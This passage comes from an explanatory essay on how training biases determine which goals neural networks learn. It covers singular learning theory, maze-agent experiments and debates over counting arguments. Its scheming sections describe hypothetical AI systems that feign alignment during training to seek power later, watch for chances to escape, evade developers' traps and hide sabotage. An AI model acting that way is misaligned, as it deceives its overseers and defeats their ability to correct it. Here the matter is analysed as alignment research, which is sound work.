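If Δλ is 202.5 and ΔL is 0.01, the right-hand side is 20,250 and n\* is about 252,000. The switch is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on free energy. With 1% more examples than n\*, the odds would favor the complex solution by about ten billion to one. If ΔL were 0.001, n\* would be about 3 million.

### When the training loss is tied

If both solutions have exactly the same loss, the first term disappears and

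odds (simple : complex) ≈ constant × n^Δλ

If Δλ is 0.5, going from 10,000 examples to a million multiplies the odds in favor of the simple solution by ten. By contrast, the Bayesian learner that compared "corner" with "cheese" as two discrete hypotheses kept its odds at 8 to 1 however many mazes it saw with the cheese in the corner.

The difference comes from the network's continuous weights. Each new example narrows the range of weight settings that still fit well enough, and the solution that needs more precise weights loses volume faster. If running to the corner has the lower coefficient, more mazes of the same kind make it more probable, even though seeking cheese fits those mazes equally well.

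The corner does not obviously have the lower coefficient. In a tie, λ measures only the effect of weight changes on mazes with the cheese in the corner. A cheese-seeking network also has to find cheese in the middle of the grid, but damage to that ability would not raise the training loss, so the ability adds nothing to λ. The corner has the lower coefficient only if recognizing the cheese in the corner requires more precise weights than running to a fixed place.

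The formula also changes when several different distributions are equally good on average. *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (Nagayasu and Watanabe, 2020) studies this case. Two such models can do better on different examples, and luck in the sample can then give one an advantage that grows like the square root of n, much faster than log n. The corner and cheese goals avoid this complication if they lead to the same behaviour in every training maze.

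### A mouse with three habits

Watanabe's formula was originally about predicting data. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends it to reinforcement learning and tests its predictions on a version of the cheese-in-the-corner mouse.

Singular learning theory can be extended to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with regret, G, and letting a policy's probability fall exponentially as its regret rises. The posterior is then proportional to exp(−nGₙ(w)) φ(w), where n is the number of episodes and φ is the prior. An agent in training collects its episodes under a series of earlier policies, so the estimate Gₙ(w) reweights each episode by how much more or less probable it is under the policy with weights w than under the policy that produced it. With these changes, the free energy is again approximately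 nG + λ log n, where λ is the learning coefficient.

The theorem assumes that no possible episode earns more than the best expected reward from its starting point. This holds if actions have fixed effects and the network can represent an optimal policy. The assumption can fail on an icy floor, where a lucky slide may earn more than the best policy does on average. For a policy that is only a local optimum, the theorem requires another condition that researchers have to check separately. This matters here because corner-running is at best a local optimum when some training mazes distinguish the goals. The theorem also requires the policy to depend smoothly on the weights, but the network in the experiment used ReLU units, which are not smooth.

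The experiment used an empty 11-by-11 grid with a wall around it. The mouse started in a random square. The cheese was in a random square with probability α, and otherwise in the top-left corner. Shorter paths earned more reward because of the discount factor γ. Each training step used 9,600 episodes, and a full run had about 8,100 steps.

Training moved through long plateaus separated by fairly quick changes in behaviour. For 25 runs with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, Elliott and colleagues estimated the local learning coefficient on each plateau:

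| Habit | What the mouse does | Mean coefficient | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drifting | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever it is | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| Corner-running | Heads for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| Cheese-seeking | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

At each shift in the mouse's behaviour, regret fell and the coefficient rose, as the theory predicts for a learner that gives up simplicity for better performance. Once the mouse had learned to seek the cheese, the coefficient gradually came back down while the policy barely changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as the network finding simpler weights for the same behaviour.

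With γ = 0.99 and α at 0.6 or 0.7, the mice skipped corner-running and went straight from drifting to cheese-seeking. For the runs that reached corner-running, a simple formula in α and γ predicted how many training steps it took to get there, with errors of at most about 9%. However, the formula was fitted to the results rather than derived from the free energy.

### How far to trust the coefficients

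Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a network of this size. Elliott and colleagues estimate it by repeatedly adding random noise to the weights, while a restraining force keeps them near the solution. They measure the average rise in regret and multiply it by 1,000. A coefficient of 329 therefore means that regret rose by about 0.33 on average, on a scale where the worst possible value is below 1. Because λ is defined in terms of very small changes in loss, these estimates are better evidence about which policies are more fragile than about the exact value of λ.

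A test also rejected a linear relationship between the coefficient and regret (p ≈ 0.0001). This rules out the simplest version of the concern that the coefficient merely reflects regret, which could happen because a policy with low regret has more room to get worse. The relationship could still be nonlinear.

The formula predicts poorly when the mouse will change its behavior, at least if n is the number of training episodes. By a rough count, a corner-running mouse misses the cheese in about 70% of the grids where the cheese is in a random square. With α = 0.6, its regret is around 0.4 higher than a cheese-seeker's. Combined with a coefficient gap of about 202, this puts the critical sample size below 5,000 episodes, which is fewer than a single training step contains. In the run that Elliott and colleagues describe in detail, the mouse was still running to the corner after 2,000 steps,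 or about 19 million episodes.

Researchers who apply singular learning theory to neural networks use it to make qualitative predictions, and they call the precise relation between the Bayesian posterior and gradient descent an open problem. The posterior depends on every region of weights at once, while gradient descent follows one path and can only move to nearby settings. In 2023, Murfet and others proposed that each sudden change in training has a matching switch in the posterior. Experiments with small networks fit this hypothesis, but no one has proved it.

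### An account of goal misgeneralization

Elliott and colleagues suggest that early policies can differ in kind from later ones. This contrasts with a common view that an early policy is a rough version of the final one, and that a system that has not reached the best policy just needs more training or a better algorithm. A simple policy with the wrong goal can keep a higher posterior probability than the best policy until the learner has seen enough data, and goal misgeneralization, they say, is arguably an example. If their mouse's training had stopped at step 2,000, the mouse would have run to the corner.

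Those designers would have known that something was wrong, though, because the mouse missed the cheese in a large share of its training episodes. The problem is harder when distinguishing situations are rare. The regret gap shrinks in proportion to α, so the formula predicts that the critical sample size grows slightly faster than 1/α and that the switch never happens at α = 0. This fits Abdel Sadek and colleagues' finding that longer ordinary training was a poor substitute for the regret-based methods. But Elliott and colleagues studied the timing of the changes only for α between 0.4 and 0.7, so their experiment doesn't test the prediction at small α, where it matters most.

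The paper also applies the argument to language models. A reward model trained on human preferences might learn to score longer answers higher, because that rule is simpler than judging quality and fits the preferences almost as well. An agent trained in many environments might learn a general habit of acquiring resources, because one habit could be simpler than many task-specific strategies. The paper has no experiments on either conjecture.

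### What Skalse and Murfet agreed on

A long public exchange in 2023 concerned how well λ captures simplicity. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse (2023) argued that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalize. Skalse, who had worked with Mingard and colleagues on the comparison between training and random sampling, thinks the parameter-function map explains this instead.

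Skalse's counterexample is a learning machine with 15 parameters that computes

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴

Many settings of the parameters give the same polynomial, so the model is singular and the theory covers it. Skalse claims that x⁴ has a lower learning coefficient than simpler polynomials that fit a single data point equally well, because more changes to the parameters leave x⁴ unchanged. If so, a Bayesian learner using this model would favour x⁴ over the simpler polynomials. More generally, inductive bias depends on the prior and on which functions the parameters produce, and the theory's main theorems abstract away from both.

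Murfet was not sure that x⁴ really has the lower coefficient, but accepted that some model with this property exists. He replied that Kolmogorov complexity and λ, the local learning coefficient, measure different things. Kolmogorov complexity measures the information needed to specify a function from scratch, while the local learning coefficient measures the information needed, per sample, to refine weights that are already almost right. The coefficient is a property of a particular setting of a network's weights, and the same function can have a high coefficient in one network and a low one in another.

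He then separated two questions that people often run together:

- How is it possible for a model with far more parameters than it seems to need to generalize well?
- Why do neural networks, out of all such models, generalize well in practice?

Murfet thought the theory came close to answering the first question, apart from technical gaps such as the difference between Bayesian learning and gradient descent. He said it was far from answering the second, because an answer would have to include facts about neural networks and what makes real data "natural". Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism.

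They still disagreed about how much the theory contributes to the second question. Watanabe's results imply that the expected error on new examples from the same source is roughly

L₀ + (λ + ν) / n

where L₀ is approximately the lowest loss and ν is another quantity from the theory, the singular fluctuation. Murfet argued that this reduces the puzzle to why networks have low values of L₀, λ and ν on natural data. Skalse agreed that the reduction is not trivial but thought that studying the parameter-function map would get closer to a solution.

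Skalse conceded some points too. He called the polynomial example pathological, thought that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks, and expected the theory to be useful for understanding sudden changes in training. Murfet agreed that some popular explanations had led readers to think the theory explained more than it does.

The claim that "the corner is simpler" for the mouse therefore needs evidence about the network, even if all the results of singular learning theory are correct. A forecaster would have to show that the weights that make the mouse run to the corner have the lower learning coefficient in this network, on these mazes.

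### A longer program can be simpler

λ and description length differ even for computer programs. Suppose a machine sometimes misreads symbols of the program it is running, and the chance of misreading each symbol is an adjustable parameter. A solution is then a program with all these chances set to zero, and its λ depends on how quickly the output gets worse as these chances rise.

If a single misreading of a symbol makes the output wrong, the squared error in the predicted probabilities rises with the square of the chance of misreading, so the symbol adds 1/2 to λ. If the program gives the right answer despite any single misreading of the symbol, the error rises more slowly and the symbol adds at most 1/3. In general, a symbol adds at most 1/(s + 2) if the program tolerates s misreadings of it. Assuming that these contributions simply add up, a program of 100 symbols that tolerates no misreadings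 has a λ of 50, and a program of 140 symbols that tolerates any single misreading has a λ below 47, so the longer program is simpler by this measure.

This could affect which goals a network learns. A policy that recalculates its route after every step can recover from a mistake, unlike a memorized sequence of turns. If training favours this kind of robustness, it might favour policies that look more goal-directed, even if they take longer to describe. This is speculative, because nobody has shown that neural network training favours such robustness.

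### Choosing data to change which solution wins

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses the free energy formula to argue that designers can get the wrong result even when their data specify the right one. It compares a simple, misaligned solution with a complex, aligned one that has lower loss. A Bayesian learner with unlimited data would choose the aligned solution, but with finite data it may choose the misaligned one, which the paper calls a simplification of the designers' intent.

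They think human values are especially vulnerable to this. A specification of them could run to thousands of pages of rules and exceptions, and a shortcut could comply with most of it using fewer effective parameters. Developers also compress trained models so they can run on phones and other small devices, which gives up some accuracy for lower complexity and might make the problem worse.

They cite work by Liam Carroll and others as evidence that real training can behave this way. Carroll and his colleagues trained transformers, the networks behind language models, to solve regression problems from examples in their input. The transformers first approached a general method with a low estimated coefficient, then moved to a more complex solution that relied on memorized training tasks. This order matches the theory, but here the simpler solution was the one that generalized. Lower complexity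 is therefore not a sign of misalignment, and more training is not always a remedy.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that most alignment methods work by changing the training data, which affects the network's internal workings only indirectly. They want researchers to understand how data shapes those workings well enough to choose data for the internal structure it will produce. They acknowledge the objections that trial and error may be enough and that such understanding may be out of reach.

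Elliott and colleagues describe a more recent technique that tries to do this in practice, called *patterning*, which George Wang and Daniel Murfet introduced in 2026. It starts from *susceptibilities*, which measure how a small change in the training data would affect the posterior average of a chosen quantity. Researchers can then look for the change in data that most increases the behaviour they want. For the mouse, the quantity might be how often it reaches cheese outside the corner, and the change might be a higher share of mazes with the cheese in a particular area.

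Elliott and colleagues suggest using patterning to adapt an agent's training environments automatically, much as the minimax-regret methods do, but patterning also requires researchers to choose which behaviour to measure.

### Theorems about unfamiliar situations

Most results in singular learning theory assume that new examples come from the same distribution as the training data. *Asymptotic Bayesian Generalization Error when Training and Test Distributions are Different* (Yamazaki, Kawanabe, Watanabe and colleagues, 2007) is an exception. It proves an upper bound on a Bayesian learner's error when the two distributions differ, and finds that lower-order terms, which can normally be ignored, become important. Knowing only L and λ may therefore not be enough to predict the error after a shift.

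Lucius Bushnaq (2025), writing at the AI company Goodfire, derived a bound that makes no assumption about where the inputs come from. Choose any weight setting w and any tolerance ε. Let v be the share of the prior's volume taken up by settings whose predictions match those of w to within ε on every possible input. Then, in bits,

learner's total error ≤ total error of w + nε + log₂(1/v)

If a perfect cheese-seeker and its near-copies make up 2^(−100) of the prior, the learner's total error is at most 100 bits plus the tolerance term, even if the mazes change completely. This bound closely resembles Solomonoff's, with volume in place of program length. This volume is related to the one that defines λ, but it requires agreement on every input instead of a low average loss on the training distribution.

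Bushnaq's bound, like Solomonoff's, requires continued feedback and allows all the errors to come after deployment. It also does not determine which of two solutions the learner will favour when both fit the training data.

In that case, the free energy formula predicts that the solution with the lower coefficient should be favored. To use it, a forecaster could train one mouse to seek cheese and another to run to the corner, then estimate both coefficients on mazes with the cheese in the corner. Elliott and colleagues did something similar with mice from their mixed training, re-estimating the coefficients using only such mazes, where both policies have zero regret. The estimate often spiked or changed direction as a mouse switched from corner-running to cheese-seeking, so it reflected a change that regret on those mazes could not show. But the estimates varied much more than before, both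 within and between runs, and Elliott and colleagues report no average gap between the two policies.

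## Arguments that count possible goals

Some arguments try to predict a learned goal by counting the goals that fit the training data, which takes less work than estimating learning coefficients. The best-known argument of this kind is about *scheming*. In Carlsmith's usage, an AI system is scheming if it aims at high reward in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems.

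A small maze-running network can't scheme, because it has no model of its own training. But a mouse that understood it was being trained, and wanted to fill the world with staples, could. If it ignored the cheese, training would change its weights, and it might stop wanting staples. It would therefore run to the cheese in every training maze while it waited for a chance to make staples, and its record would be identical to that of a mouse that wanted cheese.

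### More ways to scheme

Carlsmith's example is a model that earns reward for collecting gold coins within an *episode*, which is roughly the period over which training pushes the model to do well. The counting argument has four steps:

1. A non-schemer gets high reward only if its goal is fairly specific. It has to want gold coins in the episode, something that almost always comes with them, or the reward itself.
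2. A schemer can want almost anything in the long run, such as paperclips, staples or happiness, because each of these goals gives it the same reason to collect coins for now.
3. So there are "more" possible schemers than non-schemers among the models that get high reward.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

The second step assumes that scheming works. A model that wants staples has no reason to pursue coins if training keeps changing its goals however well it behaves, or if it has little chance of ever gaining power. Carlsmith has doubts on both points.

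Carlsmith calls this the *strict* counting argument and does not rely on it, because the last step treats every individual model as equally likely to come out of training. He compares it to guessing where Bob went for dinner by counting restaurants. Even if the area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, the count is a poor guide if Bob prefers Mexican food.

He also thinks that a large number of possible schemer-like goals can be less daunting than it looks. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of training can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to cancel that advantage, and a very large training run may have more than a million steps. But this helps only if something in training favours non-schemers. If scheming distracts the model slightly and lowers its accuracy by an average of 0.0001 nats per example, a Bayesian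 learner would need about 690,000 examples to overcome prior odds of 2^100 to 1, and no number of examples would be enough if scheming didn't lower accuracy at all.

Carlsmith gives more weight to the *hazy* counting argument. He reasons that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is good reason to think that training avoids it. He admits that this is "unprincipled and informal", but he still writes in *Summing up "Scheming AIs"* that a fairly large part of the case for expecting schemers rests on some version of a counting argument. Other arguments are about the path that training takes. For example, a model might pick up a long-term goal early on and start deliberately doing what training rewards once it understands its situation.

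His overall estimate is about 25% for a model that is somewhat better than human, pursues goals coherently, understands its situation, and has had ordinary training on varied, long, real-world tasks.

### Simplicity against speed

Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, notes that a schemer and a well-meaning model behave identically in training, so inductive bias determines which one training produces. He illustrates the possibilities with a God who wants people to follow the Bible. Christ follows it because he shares God's values, Luther because he wants to do whatever the Bible teaches, and Pascal because he cares about what will happen to him later. Hubinger counts essentially one Christ, several Luthers and a huge number of Pascals, since a Pascal can care about anything.

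This leads back to the argument from simplicity, because a schemer can have whichever long-term goal is simplest, while a well-meaning model must have the goal its designers intended.

If schemers make up most of the possible models, "training produces a schemer" may be an easy hypothesis to satisfy. But as Carlsmith points out in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, that doesn't make any individual schemer's algorithm short. He accepts that schemers can probably have simpler goals, but thinks this would save only a tiny share of a model's parameters, even if a schemer didn't need a concept such as honesty at all. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million parameters, or 0.0001% of the total.

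The opposing argument is that a schemer has to do computation that other models can skip. It must work out that doing well in training serves its long-term goal, and it must keep checking whether it can escape yet, without falling into its developers' traps. If it also sabotages their work in the meantime, it has to hide that. Carlsmith imagines a network that performs at most 10,000 sequential steps for each input. If it uses ten of them to decide to do well in training, that is at least 0.1% of its sequential computation, a thousand times the share of parameters that a simpler goal might save. His best guess is therefore that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning outweighs the benefit of the simpler goal.

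The comparison is rough because nobody knows how much performance a network loses for each percent of its parameters or computation. A model with some form of memory could also decide once to go along with training and remember the decision. Carlsmith adds that both effects could be too small to influence training.

### The same count predicts overfitting

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) attack the form of the argument by constructing a parallel one about *overfitting*, which means fitting the training data but failing on new data from the same source. A network that generalizes has to answer new questions correctly, while an overfitted network can answer them in any way. By this reasoning, there are "more" overfitted networks, so we should expect training to produce one.

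One example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. It trains on 992 of the 100 million possible problems, and such networks do generalize to new ones. If every function that fits the 992 training answers were equally probable, the network would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting any new problem right, because there are 19,999 possible answers. Counting functions also implies that wider networks will generalize worse, because they can represent more functions that fit the training problems but fail on new ones, yet they usually generalize better.

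Networks can reach the bad functions, as the random-label experiments suggest. Belrose and Pope cite more direct evidence from Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks with an extra term that rewarded mistakes on held-out data. These "poisoned" networks had nearly perfect accuracy on the training data but were right less than 53% of the time on new data, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5% on new data, so it avoided the bad networks even though they were common and some had weights close to the ones it found.

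Belrose and Pope make a similar case against the simplicity argument. They say a preference for simplicity should also favour overfitting, since an overfitted network could give the same answer to every new problem, which is very simple. This parallel is less convincing because, as Carlsmith replied, a function that fits the training data and then switches to something quite different does not seem simple as a whole.

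### Bertrand's chord

Belrose and Pope attribute the problem with counting arguments to the *principle of indifference*, which gives every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The principle works for dice because people design them to land evenly. In other cases it gives contradictory answers, depending on how we divide up the possibilities.

One of the examples they mention is a paradox that the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in 1889. Draw a circle, and inside it an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. Now draw a chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, at random. How probable is it that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle? There are at least three ways to work it out:

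- **Random ends:** Pick two random points on the circle and join them. Turn the triangle so that one corner lies at the first point. The chord is longer than a side only if the second point falls on the third of the circle opposite that corner, so the probability is 1/3.
- **Random distance:** Pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies on the inner half of the radius, so the probability is 1/2.
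- **Random midpoint:** Pick a random point inside the circle and make it the middle of the chord. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies within half a radius of the centre. That region has a quarter of the circle's area, so the probability is 1/4.

Each method treats something as equally probable, and nothing in the question favours one method over the others. The question has an answer only after someone says how the chord is drawn.

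Giving each possible goal equal probability has the same problem. A forecaster who lists the cheese and the corner as the mouse's two possible goals gives the cheese a probability of 1/2. Another forecaster might split the corner into three goals that can differ in oddly shaped mazes: "the top-left corner", "the square farthest from the bottom-right corner" and "as far up and left as the walls allow". The cheese then gets 1/4, although the network and its training are the same.

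The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed limiting the problems with the principle of indifference by applying it only to the variables that explain the others. The argument about scheming would then still work if a model's goal were a separate component that explained its behaviour, like a slot that could hold any goal. Belrose and Pope doubt that networks will have such a slot, because keeping a system flexible enough to pursue any goal takes a lot of resources. They think of goals as convenient summaries of behaviour. A frog that snaps at flies also snaps at small black dots, and in their view there need be no further fact about which of the two it is trying to catch.

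Carlsmith answered that explicit goals seem to explain some behaviour. People buy flights to New York because they want to go there, and a very capable AI system might have goals in the same sense. If so, Huemer's restriction would not rule out counting them, although one would still have to choose how to divide them up.

### Was overfitting a bad guess?

Belrose and Pope put the probability of scheming arising by itself in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1% or less. In the discussion that followed, Carlsmith accepted that his reasoning would have given overfitting a substantial probability too. He thinks overfitting was reasonable to expect before anyone had evidence about it.

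He returned to Bob to explain why. Suppose Bob's town has 1,000 cinemas and 100 golf courses, and Bob spent last weekend playing golf. Someone guessing from those counts would have wrongly predicted that he went to the cinema, but that mistake tells us little about where he eats. If the town also has 1,000 Chinese restaurants and 100 Mexican ones, it would still be odd to feel confident that he avoided the Chinese ones.

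Carlsmith also asked what the critics would use instead of indifference. If one of a town's 1,000 inhabitants is a murderer and we know nothing else, it seems sensible to spread our suspicion widely, even though nobody designed the town to work like a fair die.

Belrose and Pope consider the hazy argument no better than the strict one, because it still relies on spreading probability over an ill-defined set of "ways" to become a schemer. Carlsmith's reply shows that one failed count doesn't discredit all others. But he defends counting only as a starting point for someone who knows nothing about how training favors some models over others, and he agrees that evidence about this could quickly outweigh the count.

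Belrose and Pope disagree with Carlsmith about what the existing evidence shows. They point out that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually with their inputs, while a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. Carlsmith doubts that this makes a schemer inconsistent in any relevant sense, since it pursues the same goal before and after it notices the sign. Experiments have measured the bias towards gradual change in networks' outputs, not in their goals, which favours Belrose and Pope here. However, the bias varies with a network's design, and the experiments did not involve anything like an escape attempt.

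### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. He argued that one should count programs or settings of a network's weights, not the functions they compute or the goals they pursue, and that counting this way leads to the prediction that networks generalize.

Suppose a computer has 1,000 bits of memory and every way of filling it is equally probable. A general rule for addition takes 100 bits, and the other 900 can be anything, so 2^900 fillings compute the rule. A program that memorizes the training answers takes 200 bits and uses the other 800 to determine its answers to new problems, so at most 2^800 fillings work like this. Although these fillings may compute a vast number of different functions and the rule is only one, at least 2^100 times as many fillings compute the rule.

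Critics objected that Hubinger had not counted this way in his talk. If there is "essentially one" Christ, Hubinger cannot have been counting settings of the weights, because many settings compute the same function. Hubinger said the talk had explained the idea only at a high level.

Belrose also objected that priors over computer programs are a poor guide to neural networks. Belrose thought it would be better to use the distribution from which a network's starting weights are drawn, and that an argument based on it would not need the principle of indifference. Hubinger said he would welcome such an argument, but that it is hard to connect a prior over weights with something as high-level as deception, and Belrose had never seen anyone do it.

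The discussion resumed in 2025–26. One reader had thought Belrose and Pope's central point was important, but became less sure after an exchange with the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. If more settings of a network's weights produce each simpler function, then counting settings doesn't predict overfitting, and the fact that networks generalize isn't an objection to counting them. The reader still couldn't see how such a count would favour schemers, since it should favour simple goals over goals picked at random from a long list.

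Byrnes answered that counting and simplicity arguments are two ways of making the same point. A program that has to pursue one particular goal needs extra bits to specify it. In a schemer's program, those bits can be random, and the program will pursue whatever goal they specify.

In the example of the 1,000-bit computer, this argument depends on whether a schemer's machinery for planning and deception takes fewer bits than specifying the intended goal. Suppose any capable program needs 500 bits, and a well-meaning one needs another 50 to specify the intended goal. That leaves 2^450 ways to fill the remaining bits. A schemer can have anything in those 50 bits, but it needs the extra machinery. If the machinery takes 40 bits, there are 2^460 ways to fill the rest, so schemers are about 1,000 times as common as well-meaning programs. If it takes 60 bits, there are only 2^440, and well-meaning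 programs are about 1,000 times as common.

Byrnes thinks the extra machinery should be given little weight, because the argument is about systems already powerful enough to plan and deceive. He accepts that a schemer needs more computation and that this is some evidence against scheming, though possibly negligible. He also agrees that counting provides almost no evidence about systems that cannot scheme, such as the CoinRun agents.

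His opponent then asked what counting the possibilities adds to the argument once they have unequal weights. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. In CoinRun, when 2% of the coins were in random places, a vast number of strange policies would have fitted the levels, but the agents mostly learned to go for the coin. Another participant replied, also without offering a measurement, that under any plausible prior for neural networks, most of the probability still goes to solutions that fit the training data but generalize in ways the designers don't want.

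### Schemers and held-out data

Tests on held-out data settle the argument about overfitting, because an overfitted network fails them, but they can't detect a schemer, which passes them on purpose. A PAC guarantee based on those tests would hold only for similar situations, in which the schemer has no opportunity to act differently. The success of ordinary networks on new data is therefore only indirect evidence about scheming. It shows that training strongly favours some functions that fit the data over others, but not whether it favours schemers.

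A Bayesian needs prior odds between a schemer and a well-meaning model. Counting possible goals provides those odds only if someone justifies the weight given to each goal. Researchers have measured the prior over functions for some small networks, but not the prior over goals for any system that could scheme.

Carlsmith's 25% corresponds to odds of 1 to 3, and Belrose and Pope's 0.1% to odds of 1 to 999. The two estimates are not about exactly the same systems, but their odds differ by a factor of 333, or about 8.4 bits. In the example of the 1,000-bit computer, changing the length of the schemer's extra machinery by nine bits would shift the odds by more than that.

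## Experiments on which goals reinforcement-learning agents acquire

Researchers can measure something like a prior over goals for small agents in mazes. They train many agents, put each one in mazes with two objects it never had to choose between during training, and count how often it reaches each object first.

### Colour, shape and luck

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in mazes. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it usually chose the gem, so it seemed to prefer colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the mazes and found a more complicated explanation (*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023).

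Part of the problem was that the original environment shrank each image before the agent received it, which made the line vanish completely about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore used small mazes in which both shapes stayed visible. Their first 100 agents differed only in the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the training mazes. Most of these agents also chose the yellow gem over a red line. But when the line was green, many chose the line and others chose the gem, and most agents of both kinds remained competent.

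The agents received each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either the red or the green grid. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agents relying on the green grid went for the green line, while those relying on the red grid went for the gem. They tested this with 100 new agents and plain black backgrounds. These agents split roughly evenly between preferring a red line and preferring a green line, and this preference accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to a red line.

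People treat yellow as a single property, but the network receives it as two separate signals, so a forecaster who asked whether the agent would follow colour or shape would have started from the wrong list of features.

Even with the better list, Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain one result. Another 100 agents learned to reach a red line on a black background. Because that line shows up only in the red grid, they expected all the agents to generalize in the same way. But when offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and half the gem.

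Rare outcomes also make forecasting difficult. Of 512 agents that learned to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while staying highly capable. If one seed in 512 produces such an agent, a forecaster who trains 100 agents has about an 82% chance of never seeing one.

### Chopping first, saving trees later

If training favours simple goals, agents might learn a simple goal before a complex one, as the cheese-maze mouse did when it ran to the corner before it learned to seek the cheese. Shah and colleagues saw a similar sequence in a grid with up to ten trees, where the agent earned 1 point for each tree it chopped down. The chance of a new tree appearing at each step rises with the number standing, from one in a million with none to about 27% with eight, so the best policy is to chop fewer trees when they are scarce.

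The agent learned continuously, and nobody reset the grid. At first it moved at random and rarely chopped anything. Then it learned to chop even when few trees remained, which usually destroyed them all. After a long period of almost no reward, it learned to chop only when at least seven trees were standing.

*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 blog post, uses this example to suggest that agents learn the simplest goal that succeeds in training, because more settings of a network's weights produce it. Shah and colleagues trained a single policy on 256 copies of the grid, so the result comes from one training run, although the post treats the copies as evidence that it is reproducible.

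One reader replied that the order in which an agent learns things may matter more than simplicity. In the tree-chopping experiment, "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" both required more chopping while the agent was bad at it. The goals required different behaviour only once the agent was skilled enough to run out of trees. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a preference for simple goals from the effect of the order of the agent's experiences.

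Agents can also behave in a way that falls between the intended goal and the simplest wrong one. In another of Shah and colleagues' grids, apples earned reward, monsters took it away, and shields only gave protection from monsters. Some agents were trained on short episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In longer episodes, they kept collecting too many shields after the monsters were gone, but fewer than an agent that always preferred shields to apples would have.

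### More than breaking ties

The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied was trained with the cheese in a random free square of the top-right 5-by-5 region. A mouse that always ran to the corner square would often have missed the cheese, so "go to the corner" earned less reward than "go to the cheese". In new mazes, though, the network often steered the mouse toward the top right instead of the cheese. This is a problem for the simplest version of the view that training selects the policies with the highest reward and inductive bias only breaks ties, since on that view the network should have learned to go to the cheese.

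Such networks reach the cheese in practically every training maze, so stopping training too early doesn't explain this. In training, the network's habit of heading for the top right and turning off for nearby cheese gets about as much reward as always seeking the cheese. One could still say that inductive bias decided among policies with similar rewards, but there would be an enormous number of such policies. A forecaster who listed two goals and ruled out the one with the lower reward would have made the wrong prediction.

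Stronger evidence comes from Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mice, which kept running to the corner even though this earned them less reward in training. If training always put reward first, a network that memorized the best moves for every training maze would also beat any general policy that made occasional mistakes, and it would be hard to explain why networks generalize.

The three distances that Mini and colleagues used to predict the network's choice were:

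- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the fork to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese

The first was the most informative, and accuracy fell from 82.4% to 75.9% without it. In an example from Mini and colleagues, the mouse made a four-square detour for cheese near the corner but, in another maze, did not make a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner.

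The effect of the third distance is the strangest, because an agent that maximized discounted reward would care only about the number of steps, and cheese just behind a wall can be close but take many steps to reach. Mini and colleagues are more cautious about this effect. They repeated the analysis on 13 networks trained with cheese regions of different sizes. For the first two measures, a longer distance made the mouse less likely to go for the cheese in all 13 networks. For the third, it did so in only nine, had no effect in three and had the opposite effect in one.

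### The preferences of 298 agents

These experiments show what agents learned from particular kinds of training, but not how to predict what agents would learn from a new kind. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Jason Ross Brown and Edward James Young developed a method for predicting this and tested it on 298 agents.

The mazes were 8 by 8 squares and contained a goal object that was black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring. Agents received a reward of 1 for reaching it and a penalty of 0.1 for every other step. Twelve agents trained on one object each, and 96 trained on one object and then on a second, with 3 million steps per stage. Training for another 190 agents also included *distractors*, objects that had no effect on the reward.

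After training, Brown and Young tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some of which had a colour or shape that had never been part of a goal. They ran 100 mazes for each pair and recorded how often the agent reached each object first, or reached neither within 200 steps.

An agent's choices between unfamiliar objects could have been inconsistent, since its reward never depended on them. To check, Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, like a chess rating, so that a bigger difference between two scores meant a more reliable preference. Such scores can't represent circular preferences, such as choosing a cross over a ring, a ring over a plus and a plus over a cross. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs predicted which object it would reach more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

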